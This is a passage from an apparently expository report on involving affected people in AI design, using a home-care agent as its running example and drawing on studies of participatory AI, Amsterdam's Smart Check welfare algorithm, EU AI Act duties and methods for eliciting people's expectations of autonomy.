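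| Own | Shape the process and decide its outcome | Decide with other clients whether the agent should watch for missed pills at all, and how they will settle the question. |

Letting people create options, rather than only discuss them, matters a good deal for autonomy, because people who can only choose from a list cannot express an expectation that the designers never thought of. Delgado and colleagues make this point about methods that ask people to rank policies, which experts usually draw up beforehand. But even people who create designs may have little power if someone else chooses which design to use.

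Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. One group's ownership can also reduce another's say. If the clients owned the decision about visiting times, the care workers might lose control of their mornings. A mandate can therefore set a different mode for each question. For example, care workers could decide the order of their rounds within limits the clients have accepted, while the organisation merely consults everyone on the wording of messages.

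### What projects have let people decide

Published projects have mostly kept to consultation. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80 projects. Researchers involved them to help shape the system's scope and purpose in only 8, and let them influence the model itself in only 8, for example by changing the features it used or the threshold for putting a case in one category rather than another. A threshold can matter more than the interface. In the home-care agent, one would determine how sure the agent must be that the client has missed a pill before it tells anybody.

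None of the projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because Delgado and colleagues selected papers that described AI design, and a project that participants had stopped at the outset would probably not have produced one. The other counts are harder to explain this way. In 68 projects, researchers asked people for their preferences or values through methods such as interviews, surveys and role-play, and in 57 of these they engaged participants only once. None of the 80 papers described involving people early in deliberations about the participatory process and their own part in it.

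Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, many of whom had wanted to do more. Managers' targets, grant funding and academic timetables limited what they could offer, and they could often discuss only how an organisation would use AI, not whether it would. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. The researcher also objected that full participation would require people to come to the office and make every decision, leaving them no time to live. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, but participation does take time, and a mandate can reduce that time by letting people choose the few decisions that matter most to them.

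In companies, people who are not customers have even less influence. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what guidance recommends with what practitioners do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power over decisions. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed 10 of them.

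The practitioners had other reasons for involving people. While 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, only 11% wanted to give agency to the people a system affects. Customers' needs matter commercially, and the same priority is visible in whom the practitioners involved:

| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects the group | Practitioners who involved the group |
|---|---|---|
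| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect that group. None of the 10 interviewees described working out a system's objective with its users or others it would affect. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's management had set it. Eight reported that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests.

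Kallina and colleagues recruited most of the survey participants through a platform that pays people to take part in research, and they relied on practitioners' self-reports. They suspect that their sample was unusually interested in involving stakeholders, in which case the gap is probably wider across the whole industry. The finding is discouraging for the home-care client, because the supplier's customer is the organisation and its user is the coordinator. A supplier of this kind could therefore develop the agent without speaking to any client.

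### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually well-documented case of what an advisory body of affected people can change about a welfare system. The city began designing it in 2019 to select applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register (algoritmes.overheid.nl), the system labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. During an investigation, officials could demand bank records or visit a home unannounced, and payments could be delayed.

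Amsterdam's Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates, and could advise the city with or without being asked. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how city employees first presented their plan to the council in autumn 2021. Two more meetings followed. The council's criticism led the developers to use fewer variables and drop some that might introduce bias, such as age.

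In March 2022 the council nevertheless advised the city to stop. It considered the experiment a threat to citizens' fundamental rights, and disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city continued with the project. When its analysts ran the first model in May 2022, they found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. They reweighted the training data, which appeared to correct this. In April 2023 the city began a pilot with real applicants. Elected city council members had first heard about the project only that March, after nearly four years of work.

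The pilot ran for several months and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. According to the city, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, although the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But the journalists, who had obtained several versions of the model and data on its results, reported that it flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that deserved scrutiny.

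In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights expert advising the city, had recommended this earlier that month. The city council agreed with the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024. By then the Participation Council no longer existed. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the decision of 24 January that repealed its founding ordinance, cites an evaluation that found the Participation Council was not functioning properly.

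openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the system's development. The order of events supports a more modest claim. The Participation Council changed which facts about an applicant the model considered, which is more than participants achieved in most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. It could not stop the pilot. That took another 20 months, the results of the pilot and the decision of an elected politician, who shared some of the council's concerns. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

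A veto would have saved some of that money, but it would also have had a drawback. While training the model, the city tested its caseworkers for bias for the first time and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When the alderman stopped Smart Check, the city went back to those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the finding and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. A mandate covering the whole procedure for selecting applications, with or without an algorithm, would have let the council act on the caseworkers' bias as well.

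Amsterdam has since written a new mandate, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), which sets up an advisory council of six to twelve benefit recipients and representatives of their organisations. The council may advise on the preparation, execution, monitoring and evaluation of policy, including individual projects, but not on the cases of individual recipients. The city's executive must give it adequate information in time. When the executive asks for advice, the council has six weeks to respond and may extend this once, by up to four weeks. The executive must explicitly weigh advice that arrives on time, and may ignore advice that arrives late.

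These rules are clear about subjects and deadlines, and leave the final decision with the executive. The executive could run a pilot against the new council's advice, as long as it had weighed that advice first.

### Whether participation is a good source of authority

Some people would say that Amsterdam was right to leave the final say with the city council, since voters had elected it and not the Participation Council. In *Against Democratizing AI*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He objects, among other things, that such participation rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing governance and uses a lot of resources. He does not oppose democratic control as such, but thinks the shortcomings of existing democratic institutions need attention.

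In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out Himmelreich's argument that the grounds for participation are weak, then reply to it. He argues that participation needs a justification because it is slow and expensive and may lead to less well-informed decisions. It could be justified if a system coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives, or draws them into a scheme of cooperation, but Himmelreich denies that AI does any of these things by itself. For example, a welfare office could already compel applicants to open their bank records before it had an algorithm. If an elected council legitimately controls that office, on this view the algorithm needs no further authority.

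Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, because people in modern society can no longer opt out of it. That sense of coercion seems too broad to justify participation in design. People cannot easily opt out of banks or the electricity grid either, but few would conclude that they must help design each substation.

Their other reply is stronger. They argue that the effects of an AI system cannot be separated from those of the society around it, because developers build values into the system, for instance when they define fairness. Officials in Amsterdam defined it as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across groups, a political choice that the elected council had not made. Existing institutions can make participation redundant only if they deal with such questions. This does not refute Himmelreich, since telling the city council in 2019 might have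 been enough.

Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with him that more participation is not necessarily better, and they want representative groups to take part rather than everyone. Their main concern is legal power. If developers can decide whom to invite and which suggestions to follow, participants depend on the developers' goodwill, like the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who have no guarantee that their good treatment will last. They propose that the law require an independent person or body, trained in involving stakeholders, to take part in the design process. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and show how they had used it. Participants could contest the result, and the independent party would check it.

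The proposal brings the two sides closer than the titles of their papers suggest. If participants get their power from legislation, its authority comes from an elected legislature and not from taking part in a workshop. The two sides still disagree about whether legislators have a good reason to grant that power. Wielinga and Buijsman, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, look for a reason in how people relate to each other, because such a reason would hold even if participation didn't produce better systems. The home-care client might accept that an expert would choose the same alert rule as she would, and still resent having someone else choose it for her.

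### Legal rights to take part

Legal requirements can get the attention of people who would otherwise ignore participation. Only 28% of the practitioners Kallina and colleagues surveyed gave legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did ranked them second in importance among their reasons. Existing law gives different rights to workers, benefit recipients and other people affected by a system.

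Workers can have the strongest position when they have a works council, which they elect to represent them. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical equipment for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, so the law settles how to resolve a deadlock, one of the hardest parts of a mandate. A German home-care organisation with a works council would probably need its agreement for an agent that recorded how long each care worker spent on a visit. Unions can secure similar powers by contract.

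The Participation Act, the Dutch law on social assistance, requires each municipality to adopt an ordinance on how the people affected, including benefit recipients, can take part. They must be able to give advice early, put subjects on the agenda, and get the information and support they need. The municipality of Amsterdam adopted its 2025 ordinance to meet this requirement.

The EU's AI Act mainly requires organisations to inform people and assess risks. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including many used to manage workers or decide on public benefits. Before using such a system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effects on fundamental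 rights before first using certain high-risk systems.

None of these duties includes a right to refuse the system. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention participation but, as Maas and Moreno Inglés point out, leave it largely to the companies and agencies concerned. Under the recitals, developers should involve outside stakeholders in choosing safeguards "when relevant", and organisations that assess a system's effects "could" involve them.

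The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses such as employment and public benefits, and the later one for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

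The home-care agent will probably count as high-risk under the Act if it assigns visits according to each care worker's past behaviour, and the care workers will then have to be told. If it only fills gaps in the schedule, it may not count as high-risk. Either way, the Act does not give the client a say in who is told about her pills. Data protection law already limits what the organisation may tell her daughter, but if the client is to have a say in how the agent works, the organisation will probably have to write that into the mandate.

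## Choosing the people who take part

A mandate could give "clients and staff" a say over the home-care agent's alerts and still leave out people whose lives the agent changes. The organisation should identify these people before it invites anyone, which is easier if it starts from what the agent does than from a list of its users.

### Finding the people whose autonomy is at stake

For each action the agent may take, the organisation can ask who made that decision before, who must explain it, who bears an error, and whom it affects without their using the agent. The answers might look like this:

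| Action | Who decided before | Who must explain it | Who bears an error | Who is affected without using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder medication | The client, who telephoned the pharmacy | The care worker, when the client asks about the parcel | The client, who may run out of pills | The client, and the neighbour who takes in her parcels |
| Move a visit | The coordinator | The care worker who arrives late | The client, who waits for breakfast | The client, and others on the same round |
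| Alert a relative | The care worker, who judged whether to call | The coordinator | The client, who loses some privacy, and the daughter, who may drive over for nothing | The client and her daughter |

Designers call the people who use a system direct stakeholders, and the people it affects who don't use it indirect stakeholders. A list of users would include the coordinator and the care workers, who read their rounds from the agent's schedule. It would miss the daughter, the neighbour and, most seriously, the client, who used to make one of these decisions herself and suffers from errors in all three.

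Lists of indirect stakeholders can grow very long. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, sensibly counts job applicants' families among those affected by a system that screens applicants, but its list for a bank's system also includes "society". For decisions about autonomy, priority should go to people who would no longer make a decision they used to make, or who would be harmed by an error they could not easily undo. The care worker therefore comes before the neighbour. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, suggests drawing up a first list and asking the people on it who else to include, which is useful here because the client may be the only one who thinks of the neighbour.

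Listing the people a system affects does not reveal everything they have at stake. Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *We Are the Dirty Hands*, held workshops with 18 home-care aides and 6 nursing assistants from care facilities about an imagined system of sensors and cameras for the homes of old people. Researchers usually design such systems around the old people and their families. In a warm-up exercise about an intelligent toilet, several aides mentioned that they sometimes used their clients' bathrooms although this was forbidden, so the toilet might expose them. The designers could not have learned this from an employer. Another concern was employment. One aide asked whether the system would take her job, and replied "Disable the machine" when the facilitator explained the purpose of the workshop.

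### Ways of selecting people

Once the organisation knows which groups matter, it has to choose individuals from them. The common methods have different strengths.

| Method | Experience of the setting | Independence from the organisation | Standing to speak for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation by the project | Often good, but limited to people the organisers know | Low, since organisers can leave out critics | Little, unless others chose the person |
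| Open call | Varies; people with time and strong views come forward | Higher, though an interest group can fill the places | Little |
| Random sample | As varied as in the population sampled | High | The group resembles the population, but nobody authorised its members |
| Delegates of an organisation | Knowledge of many cases, some of it second-hand | Depends on who funds and appoints them | Strong if members elected them and can replace them |

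AI projects usually invite participants. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of recruitment for participatory AI, found that researchers look for partners largely ad hoc, which makes it hard to learn what worked.

Random selection depends less on the organisers' contacts. Claudia Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, concludes that it gives a more mixed group than any other method and can protect the process from vested interests. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the usual procedure for citizens' assemblies, in which organisers invite a random sample of the population and an algorithm draws the panel from those who accept. The algorithm uses quotas to bring groups close to their share of the population. Quotas can correct for imbalances in age or sex if the organisers know the volunteers' age and sex, but they probably can't correct for the absence of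 people who were too tired to answer the invitation.

Delegates can help when the people affected are numerous or hard to reach. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studied a municipal system and the public register that describes it. The researchers chose ombudsmen and civil society organisations as the indirect stakeholders because these groups understood how such systems affect citizens. An ombudsman sees patterns across many complaints, but hears mainly from people who complain.

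Bammer (2021), writing about stakeholders in research, gives more legitimacy to formal representatives than to self-appointed ones, and to people who serve a group than to people who mainly serve themselves. The second criterion fits decisions about autonomy badly. The client is entitled to serve her own interests when she objects to messages about her pills. She needs standing to speak for others only if she also wants to decide the rule for other clients.

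The home-care organisation could therefore combine methods. Care workers could elect two of their colleagues, and the organisation could draw several clients by lot from those whose pills the agent would monitor. It could also hold an open meeting to reach anyone missing from its list.

### Why a representative sample can fail the people most affected

A representative sample reflects how many people hold each view, but not how much each person depends on the result. Suppose 95 of 100 clients find the agent's alerts irritating, while the other five live alone and have nobody else who would notice if they stopped taking their medicine. A perfectly representative sample would vote 19 to 1 to remove the alerts.

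A randomly selected panel may include no one from a small group. In 2001 Australia held deliberative polls on reconciliation, in which organisers survey a representative sample before and after it is briefed and discusses the questions. Indigenous people made up about 2.5% of the population, so a random panel of 40 would have had one Indigenous member on average and a 36% chance of having none. The organisers instead placed randomly selected Indigenous representatives in half of the small discussion groups and held regional meetings beforehand (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This ensured that many other participants heard from them, but a majority can still outvote a group it has heard from. To prevent that, the mandate has to give the most dependent group a separate say, for instance by requiring its agreement before the alerts stop.

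A majority might take a minority's wishes into account if it knows what they are. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well people know such wishes in three studies with 3,249 participants, reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. In the first study, 987 Americans compared public servants, who took eight weeks to decide benefit applications, with AI systems that would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applicants. They rated each of the 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, and others guessed how the other group would answer (claimants for non-claimants, and vice versa).

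Benefit claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing to accept AI than non-claimants. Because claimants made up only about a fifth of those answering for themselves, they lowered the overall average by just over one point. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, in effect attributing their own group's view to claimants.

In the second study, 1,462 people in Britain could earn three pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high, while claimants made no significant error about non-claimants. The researchers found no credible evidence that people guessed better if they knew a claimant or had once claimed benefits themselves. In a 2026 lecture, summarised in Leiden University's *How False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2026), Dong warned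 that the majority may form a false consensus in this way, even when it means to help.

The third study's results were more mixed. When 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants, but gave accuracy nearly the same weight. Both groups misjudged how much accuracy mattered to the other. The differences in the first two studies are also small on a 100-point scale, and knowing a claimant is not the same as advising claimants every day. The results are still a good reason to ask claimants directly.

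The aides in Green and colleagues' workshops knew their clients far better than most taxpayers know a claimant, but they had a different job. They proposed fitting clients with a body camera, an ankle monitor and a leash. One was pleased that the system would catch a client with diabetes who secretly ate chocolate. The aides would represent home-care workers very well, but the client should not have to rely on them to defend her autonomy.

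### Information, consent and influence

Some people help to make an AI system without being invited, for example by writing text that developers use to train it. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They use "secondary stakeholders" to mean people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one, so the term differs from "indirect stakeholders". A care worker whose visit notes train the home-care agent could be a secondary stakeholder, but the neighbour who takes in the parcels would not be.

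Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder. People first need enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part. Then they can consent, which means agreeing or refusing without coercion. Consent must come before agency, the capacity to shape both their participation and its results. One interviewee took a job as a content moderator after the company showed her samples and said the work might be "slightly challenging". She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. Another, a clinical expert who labelled therapy sessions for a mental-health company, could turn down any session she found too hard.

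The interviews led to descriptions of three types of people:

- The reluctant data contributor would withdraw if she could. A volunteer moderator knew that developers were training language models on her community's work, but her only way to refuse was to leave the community.
- The unsupported activist fights for other people's information, consent and agency. One had been a data worker until a task of tagging photos of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for.
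- The well-intentioned practitioner tries to inform and consult people, which is feasible in a workshop. A researcher who used public datasets wrote blog posts for the people whose data they contained, but had no way of knowing whether they read them.

The order of the ladder's rungs is less strict than it looks. Benefit applicants in Amsterdam had not consented to Smart Check, but the Participation Council still got the developers to remove some variables. Representatives can influence a system that nobody they represent has agreed to, as unions often do. The ladder is more useful as a warning against treating attendance as consent.

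Contributions can also lose much of their meaning after people make them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 "participation brokers", who recruit participants and turn what they contribute into material for machine-learning systems. Brokers struggled to put the context of a label into machine-readable form. Some reported that participants became frustrated when the conversation narrowed from their own problems to the data formats a model required. Even when participants did the labelling, brokers kept the power to decide the categories.

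In the home-care agent's data, the care worker's remark about the pill skipped before church might become a single entry, "dose missed". The entry is correct but leaves out the dizziness. The organisation could keep the remark beside the entry and let the care worker check how the developers interpreted it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu chose projects that other researchers had recognised as collaborative, and they spoke only to the brokers. Participants in other projects may well have lost more. The brokers found indirect stakeholders hard to involve. One who worked on diagnostic tools said patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms, and hoped only for more transparency.

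### People who cannot easily speak for themselves

A woman with dementia may be unable to compare two pharmacies but still able to say that she does not want her daughter to hear about her pills. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) therefore ties capacity to a particular decision at a particular time and does not infer it from a diagnosis. It recommends stable phrasing, few choices, repeated explanations and enough time to respond. A facilitator could ask her about one kind of alert at a time and ask again a week later. If her answer has changed, the facilitator may not be able to tell whether she has changed her mind or is having a bad day.

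Relatives often speak for people with dementia, but some people have no relative available, and others keep things from their family. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older people with cognitive decline, each with a friend or relative who helped them. Many hid signs of vulnerability from their adult children. An 86-year-old woman left her front door unlocked so that neighbours could come in and help her dress, and hid this from her son. If a project had asked him to speak for her, his account of her daily life would have been wrong. The older people's own accounts were not always reliable either. One man proudly showed the researchers his alarms and calendar entries while his wife mouthed "no". All the participants could give informed consent, so the study is a limited guide to advanced dementia. For a person at that stage, a facilitator might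 question several people who know them in different ways, and treat the answers as evidence of what the person would want rather than as votes.

Children also depend on adults who have views about what is good for them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in matters that affect them. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but the child does not have the final say. A school could ask a nine-year-old to show when she wants help from a tutoring system and when she wants it to leave her alone, preferably without her teacher watching. It should not expect her to decide how long the supplier may keep her data.

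Workers may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Green and colleagues held separate workshops for aides and nursing assistants and tried to reduce differences in power, because health care hierarchies can discourage people from voicing concerns. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* treats separate meetings of marginalised people as one stage in a larger conversation with the public or officials, so someone still has to take the results to those in charge. An independent facilitator can report what workers said without naming them, but in a team of four the coordinator may guess who said it. A union or works council can speak more openly. It should also report disagreements among workers, since some aides wanted the system to remind colleagues who neglected their duties, while others called such monitoring "micromanaging".

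Individual interviews may suit some communities badly. The 86-year-old woman called herself very independent, but she relied on her neighbours every day and looked after a neighbour's husband or grand-nephew in return. Asking what she wanted to decide alone would have missed how she kept her independence. Some families regard an old person's care as a decision for the whole family. Organisers can ask participants who should be present and who may decide. They can also offer each person a private conversation, in case the family's spokesman is not the one who has to live with the result, though some families may find that offer insulting. Organisers also need someone who speaks the community's language. All 18 aides were bilingual in Tongan and English, but no researcher on the team was Tongan, and the analysis left out what the aides occasionally said to each other in Tongan.

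Pay makes it easier for people with little money to take part. Green and colleagues paid $35 an hour, plus $100 for attending both days. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a project in which residents of the Swiss city of Winterthur distributed grants, paid each participant 500 Swiss francs for at least four meetings and some online work. It also had a fund for people who lost income or had relatives to look after. Pay is not enough for a care worker, who can only come to a morning meeting if somebody else gets her clients out of bed.

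## Finding out what people expect in practice

If the home-care organisation asks the client how much autonomy she wants, she will probably say that she wants to make her own decisions. Her daughter and the care worker would say the same about themselves, so their answers don't help the organisation decide what the agent should do about the client's pills. No machine has ever rung her daughter during church, so the client has never considered whether one may. She will discover that she has an expectation about this when the agent violates it.

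The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied "background expectancies", the shared assumptions people use to recognise ordinary events and judge whether others are behaving properly. People rely on them all the time but have "little or nothing to say" when a researcher asks what they are, as Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues recount in *Breaching the Future* (2019). Garfinkel thought a researcher could see them only by being a stranger to the setting or becoming estranged from it.

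More specific questions help. The client can easily say who should hear about a pill she skips on a Sunday, but the organisation can only ask her if it knows that she skips pills on Sundays. Researchers can produce such situations in several ways, ranging from having people do the work with the system, which is closest to practice, to having them fill in a questionnaire about a system that hasn't been built.

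### Doing the task and building a mock-up

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what people need when they have to check an AI system's work instead of doing the work themselves. They ran four workshops with three participants each. Six of the 12 participants came from computer science and six from psychology. All had graded students' work before, but hardly any had used AI for it. Each group met for two sessions of two hours.

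In the first session, every participant received a printed sample solution and 41 answers to each of two exercises, with the points a language model had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the points, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers explained that university rules required a human to oversee the grading, and asked participants to try out ways of doing this. Participants then wrote on sticky notes what they had been trying to achieve, how they had felt and what they would do differently, and each group sorted its notes. In the second session, they had 30 minutes to think of solutions and choose among them, and 50 minutes to build their ideal interface out of paper.

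Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the model's, although they knew their job was to oversee it. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old habits. Afterwards they agreed checking everything was inefficient, but they disagreed about what to check instead. Some wanted to find points that students did not deserve, and others students who would fail because of the model's mistakes. In one group, a participant who had concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad about taking points away, while another, who had looked for overly strict grading, had a better time than the rest. If the researchers had asked only how much control people wanted over the grading, they would have missed this disagreement about its purpose.

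Some participants gave themselves fewer controls in their mock-ups, which suggests that more controls do not always mean more autonomy. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because they did not want to slip back into grading everything. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them.

What people do with a system can therefore differ from what they say they want, and either may be misleading. Faas and colleagues observed a gap between participants' assigned role and their behaviour, but did not ask them beforehand how they planned to oversee the grading. Behaviour could just as easily differ from a stated preference. The coordinator might say that she will only glance at the visits the agent moves, and then check every one by telephone. She might do this from habit, from fear of blame, or because the agent makes mistakes. Her behaviour shows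 that something is wrong, but not that she wants to make those calls, so the organisation should tell her what it observed and ask her about it.

A twenty-minute trial is also too short for people to develop a routine. A participant who regrades everything on the first day might approve everything unread by the third month. The researchers told participants in the introduction that oversight can be tiring and frustrating, which may have influenced their later complaints. No participant was a student with a grade at stake, and a language model had written the answers that the computer scientists checked.

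For the home-care agent, the coordinator and a care worker could take last month's sickness calls, look at the new rounds the agent would have proposed, and mark the changes they would have stopped. This takes an afternoon and some paper, and it doesn't disrupt anyone's care. The client could go through one day's messages with a facilitator and say after each one what she would do next.

### Breaching scenarios

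If there is no system to try, researchers can describe one that breaks the unspoken rules. Garfinkel's breaching experiments disrupted ordinary situations so that people's attempts to make sense of the disruption would reveal what they had taken for granted. Nilsson and colleagues adapted the idea for workshops about homes that run themselves. The 32 participants were 20 staff members at the researchers' university, who volunteered in return for pizza, and 12 visitors to the 2016 Mozilla Festival. Each attended one of two sessions of about 75 minutes.

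The researchers showed participants a slideshow about Donald, who is not very good with technology and lives in an autonomous home. In the utopian version, the house regulates the temperature, restocks the fridge, saves energy and looks after his health. In the dystopian version, the windows open for no reason he can see, the house buys food he does not want, and the lights go off while he is using them. Finally, the house sends his old car away for recycling and replaces it with an electric one. The researchers then asked whether participants would live in a home like this and, if not, what would make it work for them.

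At first the participants liked the idea, and they often dismissed Donald's troubles as technical faults that somebody would eventually fix. They began to object when they thought about their own homes. Letting the house open a window in hot weather seemed sensible until someone imagined being out at the time. Participants also found ordering by voice convenient at first, but then someone imagined a five-year-old, alone in the house, asking for chocolate and popcorn.

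Participants expected the house to account for its behaviour, but they did not ask for much technical detail. One pointed out that most people live with a gas boiler they do not understand. They wanted to know what the house was doing, why, and on whose behalf, since a house that orders a spare part for the washing machine may be acting for the manufacturer. They wanted to know this before or during the action, since an explanation after the car had gone would have been little use to Donald.

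Participants also expected the house to respond to what was happening in people's lives. One did not want to be asked about carrots while carrying 15 shopping bags. Another said someone might be eating junk food to get through 60-hour weeks, and that a house that recommended healthy food without knowing this would only make them more miserable.

Finally, participants wanted to be able to intervene. One imagined a car that refuses to start for a driver who has had a couple of beers, even when somebody is bleeding to death and needs to get to hospital. He concluded that every machine needs an off switch. Another asked what the switch would do at 70 miles an hour. The discussion moved towards a sliding scale that would let people reduce how much the system does without losing all of its functions.

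These examples are useful to designers because each describes a situation in which a sensible general rule goes wrong. But the exaggeration that provokes people can also put them off. One participant could not imagine anybody programming a house this stupid. Another replied that landlords already put solar panels on social housing without asking the tenants. An owner and a tenant may therefore find different things realistic. The method identifies what would bother people, but not how often it would happen or how much they would mind.

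Nilsson and colleagues defend their small sample by arguing that any competent adult shares these background expectancies. That is plausible for a window left open in an empty house, but less so for who may order the groceries, because they themselves conclude that rights and privileges differ from home to home. Many of their participants were also designers, IT professionals and academics, an unusual group to ask about ordinary households.

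A scenario for the home-care client might have the agent ring her daughter in the middle of the sermon. It should be about an invented woman, and the facilitator should tell it gently, because a client with memory problems might later believe it had happened to her. The organisation should not test the client's reaction by actually sending her daughter an alert.

### Story cards

Researchers can also tell participants a story about ordinary work and pause at each decision to ask what the system should do. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, used this method with ten professional designers working in Britain. They used 21 cards to tell the story of a team designing a hiking app with an AI agent called Idy. One card showed a designer who had an idea while cooking breakfast and could not write it down because her hands were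 full.

Cards often had a question on the back about what Idy could do at that moment. Some also had a flap that hid the researchers' suggestion. The participant answered first, then opened the flap and criticised the suggestion. This kept the suggestion from influencing that answer, though it could still influence answers to later cards. Each designer went through the story alone with a researcher, thinking aloud, and then filled in a worksheet. Sessions averaged 54 minutes.

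The designers were happy to let an agent rename files, keep track of versions and summarise meetings, but wanted to make the creative decisions themselves. How much initiative they would accept depended on the stage of the work and on the stakes. On one card, Idy locked the team out of the platform for a day to give them time away from their ideas. In response, a designer the researchers call Julia said that Idy could show her anything while she was playing with ideas and under no pressure, but that she would not want fun new ideas from it once she had a goal and a plan. Julia might therefore want the same agent to have a lot of autonomy one week and little the next, even within one project.

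Participants also used the cards to describe conditions that a yes-or-no answer would have left out. Another designer, Frank, suggested that the agent could record everything he looked at, but only in a special mode that he switched on for the project.

Since everyone sees the same cards, the answers are easy to compare. But the cards cover only situations the researchers thought of, and participants decide for invented characters without having to live with the result. Several of the firmest statements about keeping control came from Dylan, the only participant who had reported a negative attitude to AI. Others agreed with him about creative decisions, but one articulate person can strongly influence a summary of ten people's views.

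The designers also had opinions about what other people should decide. Some did not want clients to use the platform, and several thought clients should only be able to comment. No clients took part in the study, so they had no chance to disagree. If the home-care organisation gave story cards only to coordinators, it would learn what coordinators think old people should be allowed to decide.

### Surveys

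Surveys can reach many more people and compare many more tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) examined 844 tasks in 104 occupations in the United States. Its Human Agency Scale runs from tasks that an AI system does alone, through equal partnership, to tasks that depend on a person throughout. According to the summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), workers most often preferred equal partnership. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. Both groups could be right, because a worker may want to keep a task that a machine could do well.

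Wheeler and colleagues extended the question to everyday life. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, using 45 scenarios in nine domains, such as travel, household management and physical health. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario from each domain. The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

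| Domain | Average score | Wanted AI to do none of the task | Wanted AI to do the entire task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine domains | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

The average score for personal finance is almost the same as for all domains together, but more than a third of respondents were at one extreme or the other. An agent that did a moderate amount of everyone's banking would disappoint those respondents.

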